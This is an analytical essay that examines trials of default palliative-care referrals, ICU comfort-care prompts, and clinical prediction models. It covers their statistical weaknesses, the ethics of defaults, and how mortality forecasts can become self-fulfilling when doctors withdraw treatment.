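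The list began with national guidelines. Oncologists, palliative care clinicians, nurses, data analysts, billing experts and managers then met to revise it; the supplement lists no patients among them. The group dropped spiritual concerns and patients' awareness of their prognosis because the software could not easily extract them from the record, and the pain score because staff considered it unreliable. It gave double points to emergency visits and hospital stays because "value-based" care, which links quality to cost, was a priority for the practice.

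As a result, a tool that refers people for help with symptoms gives twice as many points for a hospital stay as for severe distress, and none for pain. Uncontrolled pain sends people to hospital, so the extra points for a hospital stay may partly reflect it. But a patient who endures her pain at home scores lower, and costs the health system less, than one who goes to the emergency department.

The score's intended target isn't entirely clear. The trial's registration, reproduced in Veeva's *Predictive analytics and behavioral nudges to improve palliative care in advanced cancer*, justifies it as a way to find patients at risk of dying within 180 days, while the published paper describes it as a measure of need for palliative care. As a mortality flag, it had a positive predictive value of about 32%, since 179 of the 562 patients died within 24 weeks. Its accuracy as a measure of need is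 unknown, because nobody outside the network had validated it. In *Building a presence* (2026), a study of six health systems expanding palliative care, similar algorithms flagged many patients who were found unsuitable on review or who declined the service.

### What happens if the oncologist does nothing

Every Sunday the software scored patients with appointments in the coming week, and research staff checked the charts of those it flagged. In the default clinics, the patient's clinician then received a message explaining why the patient qualified. The network's president and its chief medical officer were among those who signed it. A clinician who agreed with the referral did not need to reply, and a nurse phoned the patient after 48 hours.

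To stop the call, the clinician had to reply "Opt-Out" and was asked to give a reason, from a short list or in their own words. Parikh and colleagues call this "accountable justification". It makes opting out slightly more awkward than clicking a button, although one clinician opted out by replying "no".

Following a script, the nurse offered help with symptoms and quality of life alongside the oncologist's treatment, and said the first visit would take about an hour. If the patient asked about hospice, the nurse explained that palliative care did not require giving up cancer treatment. If the patient asked whether the doctor had said something was wrong, the scripted answer was that the service was open to all the network's cancer patients, and that factors such as a recent hospital visit or distress had prompted the offer. That is more than Penn told its patients, though the script does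 not mention software.

Clinicians opted out for 31 of 296 patients (10.5%). Of the remaining 265 patients, 166 agreed to a visit and 99 did not, so patient refusals outnumbered clinician refusals about three to one.

The most common reason clinicians gave, in 12 cases, was that the patient was doing too well. One man had taken a targeted drug for more than ten years and had no sign of active cancer. Another patient felt great and worked part time. These clinicians were correcting a flaw in the score, which counts metastases but not how well treatment has worked. In seven replies, clinicians said it was too early. Five clinicians wanted to talk to the patient first, including one who worried that the call would send the wrong message about the goals of treatment.

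Some of the other reasons are harder to accept. One patient did not speak English. Another was blind and relied on her son for transport. A third lived in Kentucky, and the clinician said the practice was not properly reimbursed for oncology and palliative care visits on the same day. Any of them might have wanted the visit and found a way to manage it. In usual care these decisions would not have been recorded, because doctors don't have to explain why they didn't refer a patient.

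Parikh and colleagues list fewer reasons from patients, only six, in the supplement. Two patients had no symptoms or had them under control, one was overwhelmed by appointments, one already saw a pain specialist, and one did not want to burden relatives with another trip. The sixth said that the oncologist had never mentioned palliative care and that they would rather discuss it with the oncologist first. Some clinicians had opted out in order to have that conversation, but under the default this patient was offered palliative care without it.

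### What changed, and how sure the results are

| Outcome | Usual care | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Palliative care visit within 12 weeks | 22 of 266 (8.3%) | 130 of 296 (43.9%) |
| Systemic cancer therapy in the last 14 days of life | 14 of 87 (16.1%) | 6 of 92 (6.5%) |
| Hospice referral less than three days before death | 12 of 87 (13.8%) | 9 of 92 (9.8%) |

The last two rows include only patients who died within 24 weeks, and the death rate was similar in both groups. The rise in visits is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference in late hospice referral could easily be (P = 0.36).

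The fall in late cancer treatment (chemotherapy, immunotherapy or targeted drugs) is the result that has attracted attention, and it is based on 20 patients. Parikh and colleagues report adjusted odds 70% lower under the default, with a confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.7 and a P value of 0.05. Those figures fit together poorly, because an interval so far below 1 normally comes with a much smaller P value. On the raw counts, Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small numbers, gives P = 0.06. If one more patient in the default clinics had been treated in the last two weeks of life, P would have been 0.10.

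The gap of 9.6 percentage points has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost double the observed one. That margin does not account for the tendency of patients at the same clinic to receive similar treatment. The trial had about 90 deaths in each group, but would have needed about 170 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 16.1% to 6.5%.

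The added visits also don't easily explain the size of the fall. The default added a visit for about 36% of patients. Even if those visits had ended late treatment for everyone who got one, the overall rate would have fallen from 16.1% to about 10.4%, not to 6.5%. This assumes that the 36% figure also held among patients who died, and that those with an added visit would otherwise have been as likely as anyone else to get late treatment. Perhaps the visits went mainly to patients heading for late chemotherapy, or the inbox message itself led oncologists to reconsider treatment. Chance probably explains some of the fall too. The real effect may well be closer to the 2.9-point fall after Penn's prompts.

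Neither quality of life nor patients' sense of being heard and understood improved. After 24 weeks, the adjusted difference in quality of life was half a point on a 56-point scale, in favour of usual care (P = 0.68). But the researchers did not compare the groups they had randomised. In the default clinics, they surveyed only people who had completed a palliative care visit, starting at that visit. In the other clinics, they surveyed a random sample, starting at enrolment. People who accept a visit may already have more symptoms. Only 38 people in one group and 40 in the other were still answering at 24 weeks. Earlier trials of palliative care did find better quality of life, usually with more visits, and BE-a-PAL's evidence on quality of life is too weak to contradict them.

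The default seemed to have a larger effect on patients who were not non-Hispanic White:

| Group | Visits under usual care | Visits under the default | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic White | 9.4% | 41.3% | 7.1 (4.1 to 12.1) |
| All other patients | 3.9% | 53.0% | 32.3 (6.7 to 155.0) |

The second row combines Black, Asian, Hispanic and Native American patients with people whose background the clinic had not recorded. Only about 50 of them received usual care, so 3.9% is about two patients. Two more visits in that group would have roughly halved the odds ratio. The main test for a difference between the two rows gave P = 0.06, and a secondary analysis gave 0.03. A default may plausibly help people whom doctors tend to overlook, but these numbers can't establish it. The trial does show that usual care also varied by cancer type. Without the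 default, 17.2% of patients with digestive cancers had a visit, compared with 5.5% of those with lung cancer. With it, the rates were 46.2% and 43.3%.

### A larger trial in eleven hospitals

Courtright, Madden and colleagues had already tested a default on a far larger scale (*Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients*, 2024). Their stepped-wedge trial ran in 11 US hospitals from 2016 to 2018 and enrolled 34,239 patients aged 65 or over. The main analysis covered the 24,065 who stayed at least 72 hours.

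Simple diagnosis rules determined which patients qualified, as Katherine Courtright and her senior colleague Scott Halpern explained on the GeriPal podcast. Patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease qualified if they used oxygen or had been in hospital twice in a year, and patients with kidney failure if they were on dialysis. Patients with dementia qualified if they had come from a long-term care facility, had a feeding tube, or had been in hospital twice in a year. At 2 pm on the second day in hospital, the software created an order for a palliative care consultation and alerted the doctor, who had 24 hours to cancel it.

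Those rules were partly based on staffing. The researchers had planned to include everyone from the age of 45, but palliative care teams balked at the numbers from a pilot year, and the minimum became 65. The researchers also left out cancer and heart failure, partly because the teams could not have coped.

*A scalable strategy to increase inpatient palliative care* (Raeke, 2024) reports that doctors cancelled fewer than 10% of the orders. Consultations rose from 16.6% to 43.9% of patients and took place about a day earlier. The 43.9% matches the Tennessee figure by coincidence. Nearly half the patients had no consultation even though nobody had cancelled the order. Some died or went home first, and the palliative care teams, which the trial gave no extra staff, also chose whom to see. The default therefore moved some of the selection from the patient's own doctor to the palliative care team,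 which chose patients the way it already did on busy days. Tennessee Oncology, by contrast, made sure in advance that its palliative care team had room for the extra patients.

Length of stay, the main outcome, did not change (a difference of −0.5%, confidence interval −3.5% to 2.5%). The researchers counted patients who died as having the longest stays, so that early deaths would not count as short stays. They estimated that the median stay was 9.6% shorter for patients who had a consultation only because of the default. The default added a consultation for about 27% of patients, so an effect of that size would shorten stays by roughly 2.6% overall. That is within the confidence interval but well above the 0.5% they observed.

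Halpern told Smith that they chose this outcome because hospitals had based their case for palliative care on shorter stays, and that he and Courtright had sworn never to use length of stay as a main outcome again.

Other results did change. The odds of a DNR order at discharge were 40% higher under the default (odds ratio 1.40, confidence interval 1.21 to 1.63), and the odds of going to hospice were 30% higher (1.30, 1.07 to 1.57). Deaths in hospital did not differ significantly. Halpern called the combination of more hospice and no more deaths suggestive of goal-concordant care, though not proof. Even "suggestive" is generous, because DNR orders and hospice discharges would rise whether consultations gave patients their first real chance to state their wishes or steered them towards comfort care.

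### Whether a default can be neutral

Neither programme took away an option. Winship Cancer Institute's *Algorithm-based approach improves access to palliative care* reports that the Tennessee default increased the use of palliative care while maintaining physicians' discretion. That is fair, but a default isn't neutral just because anyone who dislikes it may opt out.

BE-a-PAL comes close to a direct test of that argument. Doctors in both groups of clinics had the same options, but visits were five times as common where referral was the default. The default would hardly have mattered if doctors had held firm views about each patient and acted on them. A default can determine whether a third of the patients have a visit, even when doctors are free to override it.

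Not everyone has the same opportunity to opt out, either. In both trials the doctor had the first chance to stop the referral, and silence could mean agreement, indifference or an unread message. PulmCCM's *Atrium Health and UPenn test pressuring doctors to offer more comfort care* argues that the hospital default threatened physicians' autonomy, and expresses doubt that the health system's motives were purely patient-centred. It also says that cancelling took a separate order and a written explanation. Halpern says that cancelling a consultation was no harder than ordering one normally is.

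The patient's freedom matters more than the doctor's, and Tennessee Oncology's design protects it better than default consultation in hospital does. The doctor could opt out of the referral, but nothing happened to the patient until she said yes to a nurse on the phone. In hospital, a sick patient might first hear of the consultation when the team arrived at her bedside.

Defenders of defaults reply that leaving referral to the doctor's initiative is also a default. Parikh told AJMC that standard practice is an opt-in system, in which a patient sees palliative care only if a clinician feels a referral is warranted. Under that system, patients in the same condition get different care depending on who treats them. Another GeriPal episode concludes that clinicians can't avoid nudging patients and should therefore do it more deliberately, but warns that nudges can also be used to strong-arm people.

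This reply refutes the view that usual care is neutral, but it does not show that the new default is better. A hospital could use the same reasoning to make DNR orders automatic for everyone over 80, since resuscitation is also a default. In an interview that PBS published, Halpern argued that nudges are especially useful for seriously ill people, who often struggle to make sound decisions under strain. But people under strain are also less able to resist a nudge that doesn't suit them. Whether a default is justified depends on how many patients would want it, how much it harms the others, and how easily they can opt out.

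The phone call does well on those grounds. In the default clinics, 166 of 296 patients (56%) accepted a visit. If patients in the usual-care clinics were similar, about half of them would have accepted one too, but nobody offered. Of the patients who had a visit under the default, 84% had more than one. For someone who didn't want palliative care, the harm was usually an unwanted phone call.

Systems that don't make referral the default have so far achieved less. *A novel referral system to optimize timing to specialized palliative care* (Massa, Zecca and colleagues, 2026) describes a score given to oncologists in Milan that did include patients' own reports of their symptoms, but had no threshold and triggered no automatic referral. Oncologists completed the form at 83% of eligible visits. Over 24 weeks they referred 21% of patients, compared with 20% in an earlier group without the score.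 The study was not randomised, and referrals did come earlier in breast and prostate cancer. Still, the result resembles that of Penn's survey, in which oncologists' recommendations barely changed when they saw better predictions.

Relying on patients to request palliative care also introduces bias. Ohio State University tried an app that asked people with lung cancer, each time they reported their symptoms, whether they wanted to see a palliative care specialist. Of the 31 people interviewed by Agne, Gaughan and colleagues (2026) for *Patient Experiences With a Symptom Monitoring and Self-Referral Program*, five had said yes. Many of the others had few symptoms, but some did not know what palliative care was or thought it was hospice, despite being given a video and a leaflet. One patient who ended up in a wheelchair and in pain after surgery did ask for a referral, but doubted that she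 would have phoned for one without the app.

There are good reasons to offer palliative care by default, but whether the default also leads to the right treatment is a separate question. BE-a-PAL's registration, as listed on MedPath, describes chemotherapy and a lack of hospice referral close to death as care that does not match patients' goals. According to the Penn Center for Cancer Care Innovation, the team predicted that the default would cut aggressive end-of-life care by 15%. The researchers therefore counted less late treatment as a success from the start, but they did not ask the patients who died whether they had wanted less.

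To settle the matter, researchers would have to ask patients in both groups at enrolment how they weigh a longer life against comfort, and whether they would want treatment to continue if it was unlikely to help. Someone outside the palliative care team should ask these questions, and ask them again later, since people change their minds as they get sicker. The researchers could then count how often patients got treatment they had not wanted, or missed treatment they had wanted. The default would be giving people what they asked for if late chemotherapy declined mainly among patients who had put comfort first, but overriding their wishes if it declined just as much among those who had wanted to keep trying. For DNR orders, the equivalent test is whether patients understood and agreed with the order in their chart.

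Such a trial would have to be several times larger than BE-a-PAL because it would compare the effect between groups of patients, not just measure the overall effect. It would also need a higher survey response rate because, as Halpern told Smith, people who don't answer surveys differ from those who do. He hopes language models will help measure goal-concordant care, presumably by reading clinical notes, but the default may change what clinicians write in those notes. Surveying patients early reduces nonresponse but doesn't eliminate it. Among the BE-a-PAL patients selected for a survey, 65% in the usual-care group and 53% in the default group completed even the first one.

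## Comfort-care prompts in North Carolina intensive care units

Penn's programme gave oncologists a forecast and a reminder together, so its trials can't show which changed what they did. A trial in North Carolina intensive care units came closer to separating their effects by testing two prompts in the electronic record. One asked clinicians to write down how a patient was likely to be doing in six months. The other asked whether they had offered care focused entirely on comfort and, if not, why not. Treatment seemed to change after the comfort-care question but not after the prognosis question.

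### A rule and two questions

Courtright, Singh and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients*. It ran from February 2018 to October 2020 in 17 units at 10 hospitals and covered 3,500 hospital stays. The trial included adults who had spent 48 uninterrupted hours on a ventilator and had at least one of ten illnesses on record, among them chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, heart failure, dementia and cancer. This selection rule was a checklist, not a learned model, and it produced no risk scores, although the trial's protocol, *Prognosticating outcomes and nudging decisions with electronic records* (2021), calls it a "validated algorithm". The widow from the opening section would have qualified after two days on the ventilator.

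The rule selected very sick patients. Of these, 35.7% died in hospital and more than half had died by six months, Courtright told Smith in a podcast interview, *Nudges for prognosis and comfort care in the ICU*. But the rule was also crude. A quarter of the patients were under 57, and PulmCCM objects that the rule did not distinguish a 50-year-old with a treatable cancer from someone at the end of a long decline.

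The hospitals joined the trial in five pairs, in random order. According to the registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Prognosticating Outcomes and Nudging Decisions With Electronic Records in the ICU Trial*, each hospital had at least five months of usual care, then a year with one of two prompts, then at least four months with both.

Clinicians who received the prognosis prompt were asked for their own estimate of whether the patient would be alive in six months and, if so, how well the patient would be functioning. They did not have to tell the family or act on the answer. The comfort-care prompt used accountable justification, the technique Tennessee Oncology applied to doctors who opted out of a referral. A clinician who hadn't offered comfort-focused care had to give a reason, which went into the patient's chart.

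Clinicians could ignore either prompt, but they completed 75% of them overall and more than 90% of those for patients who stayed eligible for at least a day. Jaspal Singh, who led the work at the hospitals, remembers a prompt appearing about once a day, but according to PulmCCM it reappeared every time the doctor placed an order. Both accounts could be right if the prompt kept reappearing until someone answered it.

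### Two positive results out of 22

The main outcome, length of hospital stay, did not change with either prompt or with both, and neither did hospital mortality. Two of the 22 secondary outcomes changed. With the comfort-care prompt, 10.9% of patients went from hospital to hospice, compared with 7.3% under usual care. Orders to switch to comfort care also came earlier, at 3.6 days instead of 4.5 (hazard ratio 1.42, confidence interval 1.06 to 1.92). The share of patients who ever had such an order did not rise, Courtright told Smith.

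With 22 outcomes, at least one positive result is likely by chance. If the prompts had no effect and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, we would expect 22 × 0.05 = 1.1 false positives. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²², or 68%, and the chance of two or more would be about 30%. The trial compared three groups with usual care, which makes 66 comparisons and raises the expected number of false positives to 3.3. Courtright and colleagues report three positive comparisons, one of which is that hospice discharge also rose where both prompts were in use.

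The Bonferroni correction, the usual strict correction for multiple tests, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. For 22 outcomes, a result would need a P value below about 0.002. The published confidence intervals imply P values of roughly 0.01 to 0.02, so neither finding would pass.

This correction is too strict in one respect, since outcomes such as hospice discharge and comfort-care orders tend to rise and fall together. The three positive comparisons also form a pattern that chance alone would not usually produce, because all of them point towards comfort care and involve the prompt that mentioned it. After Smith raised the problem with his co-host Eric Widera, Courtright accepted that the criticism was fair but made a similar defence, telling Smith it was easy to see how asking about comfort care could lead to earlier comfort care.

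The size of the hospice effect is less certain than its direction. The raw gap was 3.6 percentage points, but the adjusted estimate is 6 points (confidence interval 1 to 10). With both prompts, the raw gap was only 1.6 points and the adjusted estimate was again 6 (0 to 12). Adjustment matters because usual care always came before the prompts, and hospice discharge after intensive care was already becoming more common, according to HealthDay's *2011 to 2023 saw rise in discharges to hospice after ICU admission*. That trend would normally make the raw gap too large, but here the adjusted estimate is larger. Differences between the patients or the disruption of COVID-19 in 2020 might explain this. Much of the estimate comes from the statistical model, as it did with late chemotherapy at Penn.

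Halpern, the trial's senior investigator, argued to Smith that a prompt this cheap needs less proof than a new team of nurses would. He would like the trial repeated, but hospitals will have to decide whether to use the prompt even if it isn't. That is reasonable if the prompt can do little harm, and Halpern thought one would have to be "really creative" to imagine how it could do any. But a prompt that leads to earlier withdrawal of life support could do serious harm if some of those patients would have recovered.

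### Why the forecast may have made no difference

The prognosis prompt had no detectable effect on any outcome. Courtright told Smith that the idea came from a simulation at Johns Hopkins University, in which doctors who had been thinking about prognosis became more willing to offer comfort care to an imaginary patient. The Johns Hopkins researchers later tested the idea under more realistic conditions and found no effect, but by then the North Carolina trial was well under way.

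The result agrees with Penn's survey, in which better predictions left oncologists' recommendations almost unchanged, and with SUPPORT, in which prognostic information did not change care. Unlike in those studies, the doctors had to produce the forecast themselves. They may have known the prognosis all along but lacked a reason to bring up an alternative that day.

The evidence that the two prompts had different effects is weaker than it looks, because the researchers compared each prompt with usual care, and a positive result for only one doesn't prove that the two differ. Halpern also pointed out that the prognosis prompt could have changed what doctors said to families without the change appearing in the record. Still, the trial doesn't support the common assumption that treatment will change once doctors focus on the prognosis. Treatment appeared to change when the prompt named an option,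 and someone had to choose which option it would name.

### Correcting an omission or favouring an option

Courtright and Halpern see the comfort-care prompt as correcting an omission. Professional societies recommend offering patients like these comfort-focused care as an equal alternative to continued life support, but Courtright says doctors tend not to offer it until there is nothing left to try. Singh, who was also responsible for educating staff about the prompts, was shocked at how many clinicians had never thought of raising it. Some of the smaller hospitals have no intensive care specialists, and he thought staff often felt they needed permission. His many conversations with them may also have contributed to the results. On this view, the prompt led clinicians to tell families about comfort-focused care when they would otherwise have discussed only continued life support.

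PulmCCM argues that the prompt put pressure on doctors to favour comfort care over continued life support. Doctors who hadn't offered comfort care had to explain why and were told that others would see the answer, while those who had offered it didn't have to explain anything, even if they had done so clumsily or one-sidedly. Nor did anyone have to justify telling a family that a tracheostomy was pointless. The prompt's defenders can reply that a patient on a ventilator is already getting life support, so doctors don't need a reminder to offer it. That's true, but a doctor can still fail to explain what another two weeks of life support might achieve.

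In *Critical Care Physicians' Perspectives on Nudging in Communication*, 54 critical care physicians in Boston regarded nudging as a natural part of talking to patients, though most also had ethical concerns about it.

A more even-handed prompt would have the clinician record which options they had discussed and what the patient or family had said about each. It would take about as long to answer and would show something about the patient's wishes as well as whether the doctor complied.

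Deciding between the two readings requires knowing whether treatment met those wishes better, which the trial did not measure. Its 22 secondary outcomes covered the use of hospital care, the process of care at the end of life, and deaths. The protocol also planned for nurses to rate the quality of dying, which is closer, but a nurse can judge a death peaceful without knowing whether the patient wanted more treatment. According to *Patient priorities and ICU care in adults receiving mechanical ventilation*, better data are scarce because patients' priorities are often missing from the record and may change during an illness, and researchers often ask about them only afterwards. This trial relied on electronic records, so it had no information about those priorities.

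The PAIR Center's *Prognosticating Outcomes and Nudging Decisions with Electronic Records in the ICU*, a summary from the investigators' own research centre at Penn, claims more than the data support. It credits the prompt with better "timing and quality" of end-of-life care for patients who would not have survived anyway. The timing did change, but whether the quality improved depends on what the patients wanted, and once life support has stopped, nobody can observe whether they would have survived with it.

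Deaths did not rise, which is the best evidence that the prompts did not lead to avoidable deaths. Hospital mortality alone can't establish this, because a patient who leaves for hospice counts as leaving alive. PulmCCM also reports no difference in deaths at 30, 90 or 180 days, which is more reassuring. But the trial was small enough that it could easily have missed a modest harm, such as one or two avoidable deaths per hundred patients. Clinicians completed the prompts in 1,714 stays, or 75% of those that had one, so about 2,285 stays had a prompt and 1,215 did not. If the three prompt groups were similar in size, the margin of error on a difference in hospital deaths would be at least four percentage points either way.

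### How a forecast can make itself come true

The software in North Carolina made no forecasts. When doctors withdraw treatment because of a software forecast, a mistake may never show up in the records. In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) define a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that people act on in a way that brings about the predicted outcome.

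In a hypothetical group of 100 similar intensive care patients, 40 would survive if treatment continued. Doctors withdraw life support early from half of the group, with no way of telling who would have recovered, and those 50 die. Of the other 50, 30 die despite treatment and 20 survive, for 80 deaths in all. A model trained on these records will estimate the risk of death at 80%, although the risk with continued treatment is 60%.

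Now suppose doctors see the 80% and start withdrawing treatment from three quarters of such patients:

| Treatment withdrawn from | Die after withdrawal | Die despite treatment | Survive | Observed death rate | Deaths that treatment would have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 0 |
| Half | 50 | 30 | 20 | 80% | 20 |
| Three quarters | 75 | 15 | 10 | 90% | 30 |

In general, if m is the risk of death with continued treatment and w is the share of patients from whom doctors withdraw it, then

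observed death rate = w + (1 − w) × m

A hospital that audits the model will find that 90% of the patients given an 80% risk of death have died. That is ten more deaths per hundred such patients than before the hospital used the model, but the forecast will look accurate or even slightly optimistic, and retraining the model on the new records would raise it to 90%.

The example assumes that doctors choose blindly. If they could identify which patients would die anyway, they could withdraw treatment from half without causing any more deaths, and the death rate would stay at 60%. Withdrawing it from 75 patients would still include 15 who would have lived. Real doctors fall somewhere between these extremes, but the records don't show where.

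Mertens and colleagues distinguish "transformative" prophecies, which change the outcome, from "operative" ones, which change only how it comes about. The two look identical after treatment is withdrawn, so none of these deaths can count as evidence that the forecast was right. Mertens and colleagues also expect doctors to become warier of optimistic forecasts over time. When such a forecast is wrong, doctors and relatives may see the patient survive with terrible brain damage, and they remember it. After a wrongly pessimistic forecast, the patient dies as predicted, so doctors never learn that it was wrong.

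Measuring discrimination after the model goes into use doesn't solve the problem, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove for a simple case in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. Suppose a unit treats everyone, and 70 of 100 patients in one group survive, compared with 40 of 100 in a sicker group. A model that uses only a patient's group to predict survival has an AUC of 0.65. The unit then stops treating the sicker group, and all 100 die, including the 40 who would have lived with treatment. The model now ranks patients better than before, with an AUC of 0.88.

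They also show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts acting on it, then either treatment stayed the same or it changed only where the change had no effect on outcomes. In the example above, the 80% forecast would stay accurate only if doctors went on withdrawing treatment from exactly half the patients. By the same logic, a model that helped doctors save lives would become less accurate. A hospital that judged models only by their accuracy might switch that model off and keep the harmful one.

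The proofs assume that the unit previously treated either everyone or no one and that the model relies on a single yes-or-no fact. No intensive care unit is that simple, so a hospital can't use the proofs to estimate how much harm to expect.

### Evidence from patients in coma

The problem is especially pressing after brain injury. According to *Burying our mistakes*, up to 70% of deaths after acute brain injury result from withholding or withdrawing treatment. Some patients in a coma after cardiac arrest wake within days, and others never do. Doctors use brain scans, recordings of electrical activity and nerve tests to judge which outcome is more likely.

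Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how many patients who died after a cardiac arrest might have recovered. They studied 1,431 patients who died at one centre in Pittsburgh between 2010 and 2022 and whose potential for recovery was uncertain. Of these, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis, and 564 died from organ failure or another arrest. The team asked three or four specialists from a panel of 38 to estimate each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

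In 913 cases (64%), at least one specialist put the chance at 1% or more. The paper's summary uses this figure, which sounds more alarming than it is. All the specialists put the chance at 1% or more in only 227 cases (16%), and at 10% or more in 18 (about 1%). The typical estimate was below 1%. If the specialists were right, the 40% in the worked example is far too high for most of these patients.

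But the specialists knew that the patients had died, and they had trained in hospitals where doctors withdraw treatment from patients like these. Specialists at the Pittsburgh hospital gave lower estimates than those from elsewhere. The timing of the withdrawals is also worrying, because a quarter of those for poor neurological prognosis came within 37 hours of the arrest, while a quarter of the patients who woke took more than 91 hours.

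Other evidence suggests that careful prognosis is seldom wrong. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* describes a hospital that usually waited at least seven days and combined several tests. Some patients stayed on treatment despite poor results, and researchers found no unexpected late recoveries among them. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* cites a large study in which no patient recovered well if any two kinds of test pointed to a poor outcome. But at the hospital it describes, doctors also limited treatment early in about a third of the patients whose prognosis was unclear. Decisions doctors make before the best tests, or without clear results from them, seem more dangerous than the tests themselves.

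A model trained on hospital records learns from both kinds of decision. Cheng, Ye and Wei (2026), in *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, used data from the first 24 hours in intensive care to predict hospital deaths among patients with strokes, head injuries and other neurological emergencies. When they tested the model on 5,236 patients from other American hospitals, its AUC was a respectable 0.80, but about 70% of the patients it flagged as high-risk survived. The records did not reliably show which deaths had followed a decision to limit treatment, so some of the 30% who died might have survived with continued treatment. Coma depth and ventilator use were among the strongest predictors, and both may also influence whether doctors stop treatment. The researchers warn against using the model to justify withdrawing treatment.

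*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* is more hopeful. It suggests that machine learning could make doctors more certain about the medical facts behind a judgement that treatment is futile, and cites a model that accurately predicts death in patients on ventilators. But a self-fulfilling forecast would also be highly accurate, so accuracy can't settle whether treatment is futile, least of all when a hospital wants to stop treatment over a family's objection.

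### Ways to break the loop

The most direct remedy is to wait before deciding whether to withdraw life-sustaining treatment. The Neurocritical Care Society recommends waiting at least 72 hours after a severe brain injury, according to *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*. The review also mentions patients who recovered well after doctors had postponed withdrawal for organ donation. Some trials now require a delay. Under the protocol in *Higher versus lower mean arterial blood pressure after cardiac arrest and resuscitation*, doctors cannot withdraw life support because of a presumed poor outcome until a physician who doesn't know which trial treatment the patient received has assessed the prognosis, at least 72 hours after enrolment. Exceptions apply to patients with an earlier directive, an advanced illness that rules out further care, or irreversible organ failure.

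Waiting harms patients who would never have accepted severe disability, because they spend longer on machines and may survive in the state they feared. Mertens and colleagues recognise this. The only sure way to test a grim forecast is to keep treating the patient, which may be wrong for them.

Mertens and colleagues ask researchers to clean up the data by keeping the results of an experimental test from doctors who make treatment decisions. If those doctors have to see a patient's results, that patient should leave the study. By one count they cite, only 9 of 73 studies of prognosis in coma reported keeping the results from the treating doctors. They also suggest training models in countries where withdrawal of treatment is rare, although doctors there may quietly treat patients who look hopeless less intensively.

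Leaving out everyone whose treatment stopped is simpler, but it can create the opposite error. Suppose that in the worked example doctors withdraw treatment from 50 patients, all of whom would have died anyway, and only 10 of the remaining 50 die. A model trained on the remaining patients would estimate the risk of death at 20%, when the true risk for the whole group is 60%.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising clinicians or units to work with or without a model, and comparing what happens to their patients. The North Carolina trial did something similar for its prompts, so its mortality figures are informative despite their wide margins of error. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also recommend models that predict what will happen under a particular treatment, instead of what has usually happened to similar patients. The widow's daughter needs to know her mother's chance of survival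 if treatment continues. If her mother were one of the 100 patients in the example, that chance would be 40%, but a model trained on the hospital's records would put it at 20%. The kind of model they recommend could in principle produce the correct figure, provided that the records show why doctors stopped treating some patients and continued treating others.

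## What Mayo Clinic and BJC HealthCare predict, and what they count as success

A hospital that worries its predictions of death could be self-fulfilling can predict something else. Mayo Clinic in Minnesota built a model that estimates which patients need palliative care, whether or not they are close to dying. BJC HealthCare, a hospital group based in St. Louis, kept predicting death, but it judges its programme partly by how few patients die in its hospitals. Both relied heavily on what hospitals already record when deciding what to predict and what to count as success.

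### Need, as past referrals define it

Medical records show who had a palliative care consultation but not who needed one. *Impact of a machine learning algorithm on time to palliative care* (Heinzen, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports that Mayo's primary care model was trained to predict consultations, using the records of 116,108 patients, who had 571 consultations in fifteen months. *Improving the delivery of palliative care through predictive modeling and healthcare informatics* (Murphree, Wilson and colleagues) says that an earlier model for hospital patients, built on 68,349 stays in 2017, predicts the "need" for a consultation. That model almost certainly learned from past consultations too.

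Unlike a mortality model, a model trained on this target can identify a patient in severe pain who has years to live, if doctors have referred similar patients before. But it also learns which patients doctors tend not to refer. *Disease and race-based differences in inpatient palliative care consultation* (Moin, Bayes and colleagues, 2025) measured usual care at 11 American hospitals. Patients had a consultation in 4.2% of stays at one hospital and 23.3% at another. Patients with cancer had one in 19.5% of stays, compared with 8.2% for patients with kidney failure.

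Suppose 40 of every 100 patients in each of those two groups would benefit from a consultation. A model that fits the records perfectly will still give the cancer patients an average score of about 20% and the kidney patients about 8%. If the palliative care team sees only the patients with the highest scores, most of them will be cancer patients. The usual accuracy tests won't reveal the problem, because they rely on the same records. They count a low score as correct for the 32 of every 100 kidney patients who would have benefited but whom doctors overlooked.

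Real models do somewhat better than this. A patient whose own doctor rarely refers anyone can still score highly if her blood tests and diagnoses resemble those of patients whom other doctors referred. A model can therefore even out differences between individual doctors, but not the habits they share. But two of the most influential variables in Mayo's hospital model were previous palliative care and the hospital unit. The unit gives some indication of how ill a patient is, and also of whether the staff there are used to calling the palliative care team.

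A group with more referrals is also not necessarily better off. Moin and colleagues found higher odds of a consultation for Black patients (odds ratio 1.12) and Asian patients (1.67). These patients may have had better access to help with symptoms, or doctors may have called in specialists more often to discuss limiting their treatment. A model trained on the records would repeat the pattern in either case.

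Heinzen and colleagues acknowledge that past consultations may under-represent some groups. They reply that patients the model misses still get standard care, while those it flags get help sooner. This argument holds only if the palliative care team has time to spare. If the team has ten appointments a week and eight go to patients the model flagged, a patient whose doctor refers her in the ordinary way may wait longer than she would have without the model.

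### Mayo's hospital trial

Mayo tested the hospital model in a stepped-wedge trial in 12 nursing units at two hospitals, from August 2019 to November 2020. Each weekday, an operator sent the palliative care team a list of the 12 patients who seemed to need palliative care most, a number chosen to match the team's capacity. The team reviewed the list and suggested a consultation to the ward's doctors when it agreed with the model's assessment.

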